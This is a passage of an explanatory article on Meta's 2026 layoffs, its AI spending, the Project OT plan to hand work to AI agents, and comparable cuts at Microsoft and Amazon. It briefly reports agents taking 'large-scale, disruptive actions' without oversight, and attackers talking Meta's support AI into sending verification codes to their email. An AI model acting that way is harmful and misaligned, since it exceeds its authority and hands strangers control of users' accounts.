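Meta will therefore almost certainly miss the promise it made in January and probably keep the one it made in October. Excluding the settlement is reasonable for judging whether AI spending is squeezing profit, since the settlement is unrelated to AI. But the January promise had no such exception, and in July Meta repeated it without excluding the $2.4 billion of legal charges it had just reported.

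The layoffs don't change either result. Meta's October forecast implies fourth-quarter expenses of $48–52 billion. With expenses of about $46 billion, Meta might have narrowly kept or narrowly missed its original promise. It would now miss it even with the highest revenue and lowest expenses in its forecasts.

The payroll saving is also harder to see in Meta's forecast. Its forecast for 2026 spending is $161.5–165.5 billion without the settlement, the other legal charges and severance. Nearly all of that range falls within the one Meta gave in January, before the first reports of the layoffs.

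More legal costs could follow. Meta raised its expenses forecast by about the size of the settlement, so the increase does not cover the New Mexico penalty. Li told investors that Meta also faced several more trials in the coming months over young people's use of its apps, The Straits Times reported.

### What did investors make of it?

Investors were already worried about Meta's costs before the layoffs. Its shares fell in October 2025 when it warned that expenses would grow much faster in 2026, according to Euronews (2025). Investors had known about the layoffs for six days before the 9% fall on 29 April, so the news evidently hadn't reassured them enough.

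The shares fell again after the July results, by $24.76 each, according to WFTV (2026). Free cash flow had dropped 91% from a year earlier (Fortune, 2026), and expenses were 8.4%, or about $3.3 billion, higher than analysts had forecast. Sharma and Kyal linked the high expenses to spending on AI infrastructure and computing capacity, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the quarter's legal charges and severance together came to $3.6 billion. Severance alone was equal to about a third of the overshoot. To the extent that analysts hadn't allowed for it, the layoffs made the July results look worse.

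Meta's shares rose in October. Reports of the increase range from about 2% to 7% because the price kept moving during the evening. Revenue was $1.2 billion higher than analysts expected. The Straits Times reported that investors had expected third-quarter capex of $41 billion, about $6 billion more than Meta spent, a difference equal to nearly two years of payroll savings. Earnings also beat forecasts, though outlets reported different forecasts. Patton (2026), in *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*, compared earnings of $7.40 a share without the settlement to an expected $5.46, while Riley compared $3.83 with the settlement to an expected $3.56.

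Each set of results contained a lot of other news, so these moves don't show what investors thought of the layoffs alone. They do suggest that investors cared much more about revenue and capex.

### Were the layoffs a signal?

Critics can make a good case that Meta cut jobs mainly to show investors it could control its costs. The layoffs saved too little to pay for the data centres, and Meta had easier ways to find the cash. Management was also presenting forecasts to the board, the same month it laid off 8,000 people, that showed Meta would soon have to ask investors for an enormous amount of money. Investors are more willing to fund a company that seems careful with the money it already has.

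Zuckerberg has reasons to care about the share price even though he controls the votes and shareholders can't remove him. Meta grants employees shares worth a certain amount of money, so when the price falls, it has to give them more shares. It would also have to sell more shares to raise the same amount from investors. If Meta wanted to raise $100 billion, for example, it would have to sell about 10% more shares after a 9% fall in the price.

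Meta handled the announcement oddly for a company trying to impress the market, though. A leak forced Gale to tell staff early. In March 2023, Meta had announced its job cuts together with a lower expense forecast, but in 2026 it gave investors neither a lower forecast nor a figure for the savings. Perhaps Meta wasn't trying to send a signal, or perhaps $3.2 billion was too small to advertise beside $135 billion of capex.

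## Was AI also meant to do the work of the people laid off?

On his January call with investors, Zuckerberg said that 2026 would be the year AI starts to "dramatically" change the way people work. He said projects that used to need big teams were now being "accomplished by a single very talented person" (Fortune, 2026). If so, Meta might need fewer people for the same work.

Three months later he told staff that AI tools weren't driving the layoffs, and that Meta was cutting jobs because spending on computing left less money for people. Cutting payroll to pay for AI is different from replacing workers with AI. A newspaper that lays off reporters to buy a printing press hasn't automated reporting. A company that cuts jobs to fund AI may still badly need the people it loses, unless AI can do their work.

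Meta's layoffs could have been meant both to save money and to shift work to AI. If Meta only wanted to save money, it would have sized the layoffs to fit a budget, accepted that some useful work would stop, and looked for more cuts when its data centres became more expensive. Expecting AI to take over the work would have led it to redesign teams around the technology and cut fewer jobs when the technology disappointed. Until late August, outsiders had little more than Zuckerberg's word on whether Meta expected AI to do the work.

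### What was Project OT?

On 26 August, Reuters published Katie Paul's investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). According to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026), Paul drew on scores of internal documents, posts and recordings, and on interviews with more than 20 people who knew the company.

Zuckerberg and his top executives devised the plan in January, at their annual leadership retreat in Hawaii. They called it Project OT, for Organisation Transformation, and aimed to make Meta "AI native". AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller, "talent-dense" groups of people would oversee it. Arise TV's *Meta's AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave* quotes one planning document's summary: "AI-ready tools and agents interact, workflows are automated,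 new builds are AI-first." The definition of "AI native" also included selling AI agents to other companies, which Meta started doing in June, according to *Meta用一整年证明Agent无法取代员工* (Tina, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

The idea came from a small experiment. In 2025 Ime Archibong, a vice president of product management, set up five teams of two or three engineers and a designer. They used AI tools and built prototypes in four weeks, whereas Meta's teams normally planned six months at a time. Other executives, including the chief data officer, Alex Schultz, and the head of product, Naomi Gleit, had visited Asia and admired how start-ups there organised themselves around AI. By October, Meta was circulating an internal "AI-Native Playbook" so that other teams could copy the model.

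Under the new approach, a "pod" of three to five people replaced a team of 10 to 20 specialists, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*. Engineers and designers became "builders", and one unit head oversaw 30 to 50 people with no middle managers. In early 2026 Meta tried a version of this on about 1,000 people in Reality Labs, as The Decoder's *Meta tests new way of working with "AI-native pods" to boost productivity* reported. When asked about the pilot, Meta pointed to what Zuckerberg had told investors about AI changing work in 2026.

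Replacing a team of 15 with a pod of four removes 73% of the jobs. For Project OT, executives explored slightly smaller cuts, which would have shrunk many teams by as much as 60%. Meta would move some of the people to new units, lay off others, close vacancies, and push out employees it considered poor performers. It planned two waves, in May and November. One human-resources executive projected that the layoffs would match or exceed Meta's cuts of around 25% three years earlier.

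A quarter of Meta's headcount in March was about 19,500 people. If that projection reflected Meta's plan, the 8,000 layoffs in May were less than half of the planned cuts. But the projection came from one executive, and Arise TV reports that Meta abandoned the November wave before deciding how many people to lay off. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, suspects a company-wide cut of 30% to 40%, but this is a guess based on the size of the team scenarios.

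Even the full plan wouldn't have come close to paying for the data centres. At the $400,000 per employee assumed earlier, 19,500 jobs cost $7.8 billion a year, about 6% of the capital spending Meta forecast in January.

Meta had another use for some of the money. It wanted to offer large pay packages to top AI engineers, people familiar with the planning told Reuters. It also built a tool to identify "Irreplaceable Talent", according to TechSpot. This makes it more likely that Gale's "other investments" included pay for AI engineers as well as servers.

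### What did Meta say about the report?

Meta confirmed that Project OT existed and described it as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move people into priority work, such as producing training data for its AI models. It also confirmed scenarios for shrinking some teams by 60%, but wouldn't name the teams, and said that several major units were excluded. Meta said that moving people to other jobs had always been an option and that it had never intended to cut 60% of its whole workforce.

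In that last denial, Meta rejected a claim that Reuters hadn't made. Its better point was that planners consider many scenarios that a company never adopts. "We didn't move forward with every scenario", it said, "and it was never assumed we would". The discussion of a 60% cut in the document therefore doesn't mean that Meta ordered one.

But the reply is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's statement to staff in April that the layoffs were unrelated to Meta's reorganisation around AI. In the reply, Meta said it had asked teams to plan for "redeployments, open role closures and cuts" as part of a company restructuring. All three happened that spring. According to the planning documents, the May layoffs were the first wave of the project whose stated purpose was to hand work to AI.

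His narrower statement, that efficiency from AI tools wasn't driving the cuts, could still have been true. Meta may have been cutting jobs hoping for efficiency it didn't yet have.

### The staff revolt

Employees worked much of this out for themselves. When Reuters reported in March that Meta might lay off 20% or more of its staff, executives told ordinary employees little about it. They gave senior managers talking points about how jobs would "evolve" because of AI.

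Then Meta began recording its US employees' keystrokes and mouse movements, and many concluded that they were training their own replacements. They posted a flood of complaints on Meta's internal network, and some confronted Bosworth, who led the AI transformation. Efforts to organise a union or a similar group gained support.

In Meta's half-yearly Pulse survey, the share of favourable responses fell from 74% to 55%. Some of that drop would have happened with any large layoff, especially one with nearly a month between the announcement and the emails. Still, the employees' suspicion was reasonable, because Meta wanted agents that could do office work, was using its staff to train them, and had planners working out how many fewer people it would need.

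The pods also caused problems. Their leaders ran the daily work but were not managers, and one complained of having no management training and no access to the tools for rating staff.

### Were the agents doing the work?

Meta's infrastructure teams were worried about AI-written code by March, when an internal post warned of "reliability warning signs". A post in April said that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute".

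Reuters also obtained four internal measures, which Cornelißen (2026) presents in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* for the German site KIberblick. The last column shows each measure on a scale where the previous year equals 100.

| Measure | Change from a year earlier | Year before = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | up 220% | 320 |
| New or improved features that reached users | up 36% | 136 |
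| Major technical and security incidents | up 40% | 140 |
| Time employees spent resolving them | up 70% | 170 |

Bosworth gave the first two figures in an internal post in early June. Meta declined to comment on the incident figures.

The 220% and 36% figures count different things, so the gap between them can't establish that most of the AI's code was noise, as Tina believes. A change that makes an internal database faster, for example, may be useful without ever appearing to users as a feature. The incidents are harder to excuse, because there were more of them and each took about a fifth longer to resolve, if the two incident figures cover the same incidents.

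One failure became public in June. Attackers told Meta's AI customer-support tool that they had been locked out of an Instagram account and asked it to send the verification code to an email address they controlled, which it did. They got into several well-known accounts this way, including the dormant Obama White House account.

Still, Meta shipped 36% more features over the year with roughly the same headcount. If AI caused the whole increase, and the extra features were as good as the old ones, Meta could have shipped the previous year's number with about 26% fewer people. That is close to the human-resources executive's projection but far short of a 60% cut, which would require each remaining employee to do two and a half times as much.

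An example shows how so much extra code can produce so few extra features. Suppose a feature takes 100 hours to reach users, with 40 spent writing code and 60 spent deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and releasing it. If AI makes writing code 3.2 times as fast, that part takes 12.5 hours and the total falls to 72.5, so the team can ship 38% more features. Even if writing code took no time, the other 60 hours would remain, so the team could shrink by at most 40% without shipping fewer features. To cut the team by 60%, Meta needed agents that could also do much of the planning, reviewing and testing.

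Meta's figures compare one year with the next, so they also reflect everything else that changed at the company, which was a great deal that spring. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, provides an outside check. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. Those numbers are surprisingly close to Meta's. The resemblance is partly luck, because 180% is the top of a range, but it suggests that Meta would have seen a gap of this kind even with a better-run reorganisation.

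Meta's figures cover the tools its employees had in the year to early June. The models have improved a good deal since, so all of this is weak evidence of what agents can do now.

### Why did Zuckerberg cancel the November layoffs?

On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg met senior executives and stopped the planning for the second wave. Reuters couldn't find out why.

By then it was too late to stop the first wave. Singapore is 15 hours ahead of California in May, so if the meeting took place in California, employees in Singapore had already received their layoff emails. He could still change the November cuts.

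The staff revolt explains the timing best. Nothing is known to have happened to the agents that night, but thousands of angry people were about to lose their jobs, and their colleagues would read whatever Zuckerberg wrote next. Meta's later actions were also mostly aimed at morale. Zuckerberg promised more stability, and Meta paused the tracking programme, let some engineers return to their old teams and improved the office perks.

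Disappointment with the agents probably mattered too. Bosworth posted the 220% and 36% figures about two weeks after the decision, so they can't have prompted it in that form. But executives had the warnings from March and April, and may have seen earlier versions of the same data. If the agents couldn't take over the work, a second wave of layoffs would have left Meta with fewer people to do much the same amount of work. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* also presents the weak results and the backlash together as a sufficient explanation.

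Reuters mentions a third pressure, which is that some investors were asking what Meta had to show for its AI spending. This is a less convincing reason to cancel layoffs, since Meta's shares had tended to rise when it announced them. Investors' doubts might have made Zuckerberg less willing to risk reorganizing the company around AI, but they were also a reason to keep the savings from layoffs.

Zuckerberg cancelled the second wave of layoffs only three weeks after Meta raised its capex forecast. If Meta had been cutting jobs purely to fund its data centres, the higher forecast would have given it more reason to go ahead in November. So the second wave must have depended on something besides the need for cash, and the planning documents describe what that was.

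The first wave went ahead even though the agents were disappointing. That would fit a layoff meant to save money, but it isn't strong evidence, because Meta had announced the layoff a month before and was hours from carrying it out.

### "Super optimistic"

In his memo of 12 June, Zuckerberg admitted making mistakes and blamed "the complexity of these changes" (The News International, *Mark Zuckerberg addresses more Meta layoff concerns after admitting ‘mistakes’*, 2026). He said management was looking for new roles for the people it had assigned to train AI models, and promised to spend more on team-building (Gupta, *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026*, 2026).

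These were mistakes in how Meta had treated people. He didn't say until a company meeting in early July that Meta had been wrong about the technology.

There he told staff that the development of agents over at least the past four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", and that Meta's bets on its new structure "haven't come to fruition yet". He said that when executives began planning the restructuring in January and February, his "top people" were worried that Meta wouldn't adapt fast enough. The executives were also "super optimistic" at the time about tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Zuckerberg ‘Admits’ Meta’s Layoffs Were Ineffective* (Marneedi, 2026) reproduces these passages from the Reuters account.

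Marneedi's headline goes further than what Zuckerberg said, even with its quotation marks. He was talking about agents and team structures, and didn't say whether the layoffs had saved money or whether he regretted them.

Still, this is the best evidence on the question, because it came from Zuckerberg himself and didn't flatter him. Executives planned the restructuring when they expected agents to improve quickly, but after four months of slower progress, the agents the new structure relied on still weren't ready. Together with the planning documents, his July account means that AI was supposed to do at least some of the work of the people who left in May, though it mostly couldn't when they left.

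Many of the 7,000 people Meta transferred were meant to close that gap. Meta says data from the Applied AI Engineering unit helped train a model it released in July.

### Could it have been something else?

Meta had wanted fewer managers for years, regardless of AI agents. When it cut about 600 jobs in its AI division in October 2025, Wang, the division's head, explained that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" (Fortune, 2025), a reason that doesn't depend on AI doing the work of the people laid off.

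If removing managers had been the main reason for the May layoffs, Meta would have left most other employees alone. It did remove many managers and give the remaining ones far more people to supervise, but it also laid off nearly 1,000 engineers in California and Washington who managed nobody, and closed thousands of vacancies. Removing managers was also part of the AI plan, since the playbook proposed "agent-assisted analysis" to help set a team's daily priorities, which is a large part of a middle manager's job.

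In 2022, Zuckerberg himself attributed Meta's layoffs to overhiring. Gergely wonders what the point of those layoffs was, since Meta hired so many people afterwards. Gergely overstates the rebound by saying that headcount was back at its 2022 level by 2025, when Meta had regained only about three-fifths of the jobs it cut, but Meta had certainly been hiring quickly again.

A company with too many people should be able to lose some without much trouble. But Gergely spoke to people at Meta whose teams had shrunk by 30% to 40% and were struggling to cope, and TechSpot reports that headcount in some engineering units had fallen by as much as 30% by the end of May. Those losses include transfers, though, and even an overstaffed team might struggle after losing a third of its members, particularly if Meta had moved the engineers who knew its systems best. So Meta may well have been somewhat overstaffed,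 but overhiring doesn't explain why its planners spent months designing teams around agents.

Meta also cuts jobs often. Fortune reported in February 2025 that the company was laying off employees it rated as its lowest performers while speeding up its hiring of machine-learning engineers. Meta has had a new reason for layoffs in most years since 2022, so it would probably have cut some jobs in 2026 regardless of AI. But that pattern doesn't explain as easily why it would cut a tenth of the company and plan a second wave of layoffs.

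Meta's executives mostly didn't credit AI for the layoffs in public, but they had a serious plan for it in private. This is roughly the reverse of what critics of technology companies often suspect, which is that AI is an excuse to make ordinary cost-cutting sound far-sighted. Gale's memo didn't mention AI, Li talked about infrastructure costs, and Zuckerberg told employees outright that AI tools weren't the reason. Zuckerberg wasn't consistent, though, because he also told investors that AI let one person do the work of many. In private, the company had a code name, a playbook, pilots and two dated waves of cuts.

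Gergely has a different theory, that Zuckerberg fears a faster start-up could do to Meta what Facebook did to Myspace. Facebook overtook Myspace in 2008 with about half as many employees, and Myspace had collapsed three years later. This fear would explain Meta's hurry at a time of record revenue better than overhiring or a shortage of cash does. Gergely calls the theory a hunch, but Zuckerberg has said that executives worried in January about adapting too slowly, which supports it. The theory gives a reason for Project OT, and is compatible with the idea that Meta expected AI to do people's work.

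### Has Meta given up on the plan?

Zuckerberg has said only that he doesn't expect more company-wide layoffs this year. Engadget reported that employees noticed both qualifications and worried that Meta would make smaller cuts in 2026 or another large one in 2027. In June he declined to make a broader promise, saying that "the world is changing in ways that are out of our control", according to Prokerala's *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026* (2026).

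Reuters couldn't determine what Meta now plans to do with its workforce. The company has run an advertisement about "betting on people", and Zuckerberg has published an essay in which he presents Meta's AI as a way to give workers more power, not to automate their jobs.

But Meta hasn't gone back to its old way of working. At least 11 units had adopted pods by June. In September, Meta was encouraging employees to use its own agent platform while dropping the expectation that they use as much AI as possible, according to a Wired report relayed in *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* (Pearl, 2026). Meta may have dropped that expectation because of cost, since Li had already listed fees for other companies' models among its rising expenses.

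In October the company published an engineering article by Guo, Luo and colleagues (2026), *How Meta Built Forum With AI-Native Engineering*. Forum is a new app for following conversations in Facebook groups more closely, and the article presents it as the product of a new way of working. Meta's planners had used the phrase "AI native" for Project OT, so the company evidently doesn't think the idea failed along with the November layoffs.

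In July, Zuckerberg predicted that agents would start to deliver more within three to six months, or by early January 2027. His assurance about layoffs expires on 31 December.

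## Did other technology companies make the same trade?

On 23 April, a few hours before news of Gale's memo broke, Microsoft offered thousands of its American employees money to leave. Wagner and Ford reported the two announcements together, as attempts to offset heavy spending on AI. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet each spent more on capex than Meta in the third quarter of 2026, so if AI spending pushes companies to cut staff, all three should have cut heavily too. All three did try to shrink at least part of their workforce, but the companies that spent the most didn't make the deepest cuts.

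### Microsoft's buyouts

Microsoft offered voluntary retirement to US employees at or below the level of senior director whose age and years of service added up to at least 70, excluding staff on sales incentive plans. For example, a 52-year-old with 18 years of service would qualify, according to Human Resources Director's *Microsoft offers to buy out 7% of its workforce*. About 8,750 people, or 7% of the US workforce, were eligible. It was the first such offer in Microsoft's 51 years, according to The Seattle Times.

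Those who accepted would get between 8 and 39 weeks of base pay, up to five years of health cover and continued vesting of their shares, according to an internal summary seen by GeekWire. Most grades would get one week of pay for every six months of service, so the 52-year-old would get 36 weeks. Meta's severance formula would have given an American with the same service 52 weeks of pay, but only 18 months of health cover.

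Microsoft's chief people officer, Amy Coleman, told staff in July that more than 30% of eligible employees had accepted the company's voluntary exit offer. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer*, put the number who accepted at around 3,000. The programme cost less than the $900 million Microsoft had expected, which works out to something under $300,000 for each person who left, possibly twice what Meta paid in severance.

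The retirements didn't prevent layoffs. On 6 July Microsoft cut another 4,800 jobs, mostly in its commercial business and its Xbox gaming division. In October it made a second offer to about 60,000 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and India, 27% of its workforce. The terms were less generous, with a minimum of eight weeks' pay in the US. Employees had until the first week of December to decide.

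Millward calculated that 18,000 people would leave if the take-up matched the spring's. That seems far too high, because the spring offer went to people near retirement and included years of health cover, whereas the autumn offer went to people of any age. Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift* that a Microsoft spokesperson, when asked what to expect, pointed to similar programmes at other companies, where 3% to 5% had accepted. At that rate, 1,800 to 3,000 people would leave.

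### What Microsoft said about it

Coleman wrote in her April memo that she had never seen the company move with such urgency, and that keeping up the pace meant "simplifying to support everyone". Six days later, Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, told investors that Microsoft was "building high-performing teams that operate with pace and agility" and that it expected headcount to keep falling, CFO Dive reported. On the same call, she forecast more than $40 billion of capital spending for the quarter. Neither was quoted as saying that reducing headcount helped to pay for the capital spending.

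Coleman was more direct about automation, writing in *The latest in our company transformation* that the jobs Microsoft cut in July "are not being replaced by AI", although AI was changing how people worked and could now do some of their tasks. She described the layoffs as a way to focus "our people, investments, and energy" on the company's priorities, about the closest she came to Gale's "offset".

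The investment bank KeyBanc, cited by Millward, read the October offer as an attempt to protect profit margins while infrastructure costs rose. This resembles the best explanation of Meta's layoffs. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) in April suggested that companies choosing buyouts need the work done but may be paying too much for it. That would fit an offer aimed at long-serving staff, who tend to be expensive, and it could be true even if AI did none of their work.

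By July, about 7,800 people had left Microsoft through the retirement programme and the layoffs, almost exactly as many as Meta laid off in May, but Microsoft is nearly three times as large. If each person who left had cost $400,000 a year, the figure used earlier for Meta, Microsoft would save $3.1 billion a year, less than 2% of the roughly $170 billion that Hood expected it to spend on capex in calendar 2026.

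Microsoft's record is also evidence against a simple link between capex and layoffs. It laid off more than 15,000 people in 2025. Its capex was higher in 2026, yet even with the retirements and 3,000 acceptances in the autumn, it would lose fewer than 11,000. Microsoft announced 9,000 layoffs in July 2025 alone, but its headcount fell by only 5,000 in the year to June 2026, so it must have hired thousands of people to replace some of those it lost.

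### Amazon

Amazon is the biggest spender of the group. Its capital spending was $128 billion in 2025, and it planned $200 billion for 2026 but raised that to $220 billion in July, mainly because memory chips had become more expensive (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). The money also covers robots and satellites.

Amazon laid off about 30,000 people between late 2025 and early 2026, before Meta or Microsoft made their April announcements. That was about 2% of its roughly 1.56 million employees, most of whom work in warehouses and delivery. But Amazon has only about 350,000 corporate employees, according to Daily Sabah's *Amazon earnings beat estimates on surging cloud growth*, and the first 14,000 cuts all fell on them. If nearly all the other cuts did too, Amazon laid off almost 9% of its corporate employees, close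 to Meta's 10%.

Amazon cited rapid advances in generative AI as a prime motive for those first 14,000 cuts, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon’s Q3 results highlight AI’s growing influence across the organization*. But Andy Jassy, the chief executive, said "Really, it's culture". Outlook Business' *Amazon Beats Street View in Q3 Earnings* describes this as reducing bureaucracy at a company whose corporate headcount had tripled between 2017 and 2022. Both reasons may be true, since a company that hired too many managers might not remove them until AI gives it a reason to reorganise.

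Amazon did not list paying for data centres among its reasons for the layoffs, though it was short of spare cash. Its free cash flow over the twelve months to September 2026 was minus $42.4 billion, which Amazon (2026) attributed mainly to AI investment. Cutting 30,000 jobs at $400,000 each would save $12 billion a year, or about 5% of its 2026 capex, but Amazon probably saved less than that.

### Is Alphabet a counterexample?

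Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) put the combined 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at more than $700 billion. Subtracting the other three companies' forecasts leaves at least about $170 billion for Alphabet, more than Meta's $140 billion.

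Herrera's October review of how the big technology companies had trimmed their workforces mentions Google only for offering buyouts to selected employees in June. Those buyouts were milder than Meta's 10% layoff, even though Alphabet was under pressure too. It spent more cash than it generated in the third quarter, and its shares fell sharply after the results. If Alphabet can spend this much on AI without a large round of layoffs, the spending alone doesn't explain Meta's layoffs.

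| Company | Capex | Job cuts | Headcount | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $72.2 billion in 2025, $135–145 billion forecast for 2026 | about 8,000 in May 2026, 10% of staff | 66,775, down 15% in the year to September 2026 | efficiency, and offsetting other investments |
| Microsoft | about $145 billion in the year to June 2026, about $170 billion forecast for calendar 2026 | about 3,000 retirements and 4,800 layoffs by July 2026, 3.5% of staff | 223,000, down 2% in the year to June 2026 | pace, simplicity and changing priorities |
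| Amazon | $128 billion in 2025, about $220 billion forecast for 2026 | about 30,000 from late 2025 to early 2026, 2% of all staff | 1.58 million, up 2% in the year to September 2025, before the layoffs | culture, and advances in AI |
| Alphabet | at least $170 billion in 2026, by subtraction | buyouts for selected staff in June 2026 | – | – |

Oracle, which sells business software and cloud computing, also cut engineering, sales and customer support jobs in the autumn. Millward lists it with Intel, Cisco and Nutanix among technology companies laying people off as they move money into AI.

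### Does more spending mean deeper cuts?

Meta had the lowest capex of the four companies in the table and made the deepest cut. That could be because Meta is smaller, so its capex is larger relative to its revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's capex was 54% of its revenue. Microsoft's $45.2 billion was 49% of its revenue. Amazon's $75.9 billion, reported by 鲍 in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* on the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻, was 38%.

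Meta does rank first on this measure, but the gap between Meta and Microsoft is too small to explain why their layoffs differed so much in size. Free cash flow doesn't explain the difference either. Amazon's was the most negative, while Meta's was still positive when it announced the layoffs.

A better explanation may be that Microsoft and Amazon, like Alphabet, rent computing power to other businesses, which were buying all they could get. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew by 48% in the third quarter, and Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 39%. "We still have demand that exceeds supply", Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told analysts. With that demand, the cloud companies had less need than Meta, which depends on advertising, to point to a smaller payroll as an offset to AI spending.

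Four companies are too few to settle the question. They also differ in how many people they hired during the pandemic, how well their other businesses are doing and how inclined their chief executives are to reorganise. Microsoft's July layoffs fell partly on Xbox, which was struggling, and Microsoft might have cut those jobs even without AI.

### How many layoffs do employers blame on AI?

The most widely quoted count of job cuts comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the cuts that US-based employers announced and sorts them by industry and the reason the employer gave.

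Employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. More than half of the decrease came from government, where cuts fell by 92%. But technology companies announced 178,450 cuts, more than any other industry and 16% more than a year earlier.

Employers attributed 142,393 of the year's cuts, or 21%, to AI, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That was 160% more than a year earlier, which implies about 55,000 in the same months of 2025, or roughly 5% of that year's total. The share attributed to AI rose while total layoffs fell.

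The monthly figures are erratic, though. In November employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts, more than 16 times the October figure. A single announcement is a likelier cause than a sudden improvement in AI. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, said in November that it would use automation to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30%. Consumer products companies accounted for 16,807 of the month's cuts, and Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, for 15,790. If most of those cuts were Procter & Gamble's, one company produced most of the jump. Procter & Gamble plans to spread the reduction over the years to 2030, so few of those people lost their jobs in November.

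A count like this can also leave out jobs that disappear without a layoff. Meta closed 6,000 vacancies and did not replace thousands of employees who left. EMARKETER wrote that Amazon was reportedly planning to use robots to avoid filling more than 500,000 warehouse jobs as its sales grew. If that happens, automation will have had a large effect on employment at Amazon, but very little of it may appear in announced job cuts.

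### Why a stated reason isn't a cause

The bigger weakness is that Challenger's count depends on what employers say. They can have reasons to exaggerate AI's role, since investors would rather hear about automation than about weak sales or overhiring. But they can also have reasons to play it down, as Zuckerberg had when he told angry employees that AI tools weren't driving the layoffs. Anyone who classified the May layoffs by Gale's memo alone would not have attributed them to AI.

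Amazon's 14,000 job cuts are similarly hard to classify. They count as AI layoffs based on the motive EMARKETER reported, but as ordinary restructuring based on Jassy's account.

Even an honest employer that cites AI may mean either that software can do the work or that it needs the money for AI. Challenger's total doesn't separate the two, but the kind of company is a rough guide. Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate, which is also cutting staff as it adopts AI, use the technology but have no giant data centres to pay for. The same is true of Block, Snap and Atlassian, three technology companies that blamed AI for large layoffs earlier in the year. When such companies cite AI, they presumably mean they expect it to do some of the work. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon could mean either, because they do have giant data centres to pay for.

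By that test, most of the November cuts blamed on AI were not the trade Meta made. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer: "These are consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies". He said these companies were tying AI to long-term plans for how work gets done.

Such claims are easier to judge when employers say which work AI will change. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger's firm and Lightcast, a labour-market data company, both want employers to name the tasks involved. Procter & Gamble at least named a part of its business and a date. Meta named neither in public, though its planning documents for Project OT were detailed.

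Several studies cited by 中财网 found that AI had not yet caused mass unemployment, although layoffs were more common at large companies that had adopted it, and younger workers were more affected. That difference is only a correlation, and large companies that adopted AI early may also be the ones that hired the most people in 2021. US unemployment was low in October, at 4.1%, but the economy is so large that all the layoffs in this section could leave the rate nearly unchanged.

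### How unusual was Meta?

Meta cut a larger share of its workforce than the other companies did, though Amazon came close if you count only its office staff. Meta also gave employees less choice. Microsoft let about 3,000 people choose whether to leave before it laid anyone off in July, while Meta's employees waited nearly a month to find out whether they had lost their jobs.

Li and Zuckerberg both linked the layoffs to Meta's spending on infrastructure, while Microsoft's executives talked about pace and priorities, and Jassy talked about culture. Gale's memo was vague, but Meta's employees eventually got a franker explanation than those at Microsoft or Amazon.

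Oddly, Meta was the one to say this, though it had the least to gain from the trade. Its 2026 capex is about $2.1 million per remaining employee, compared with about $760,000 at Microsoft. If Microsoft cut a tenth of its staff and saved $400,000 per person, the savings would cover about 5% of its capex, roughly twice the share that Meta's layoffs covered.
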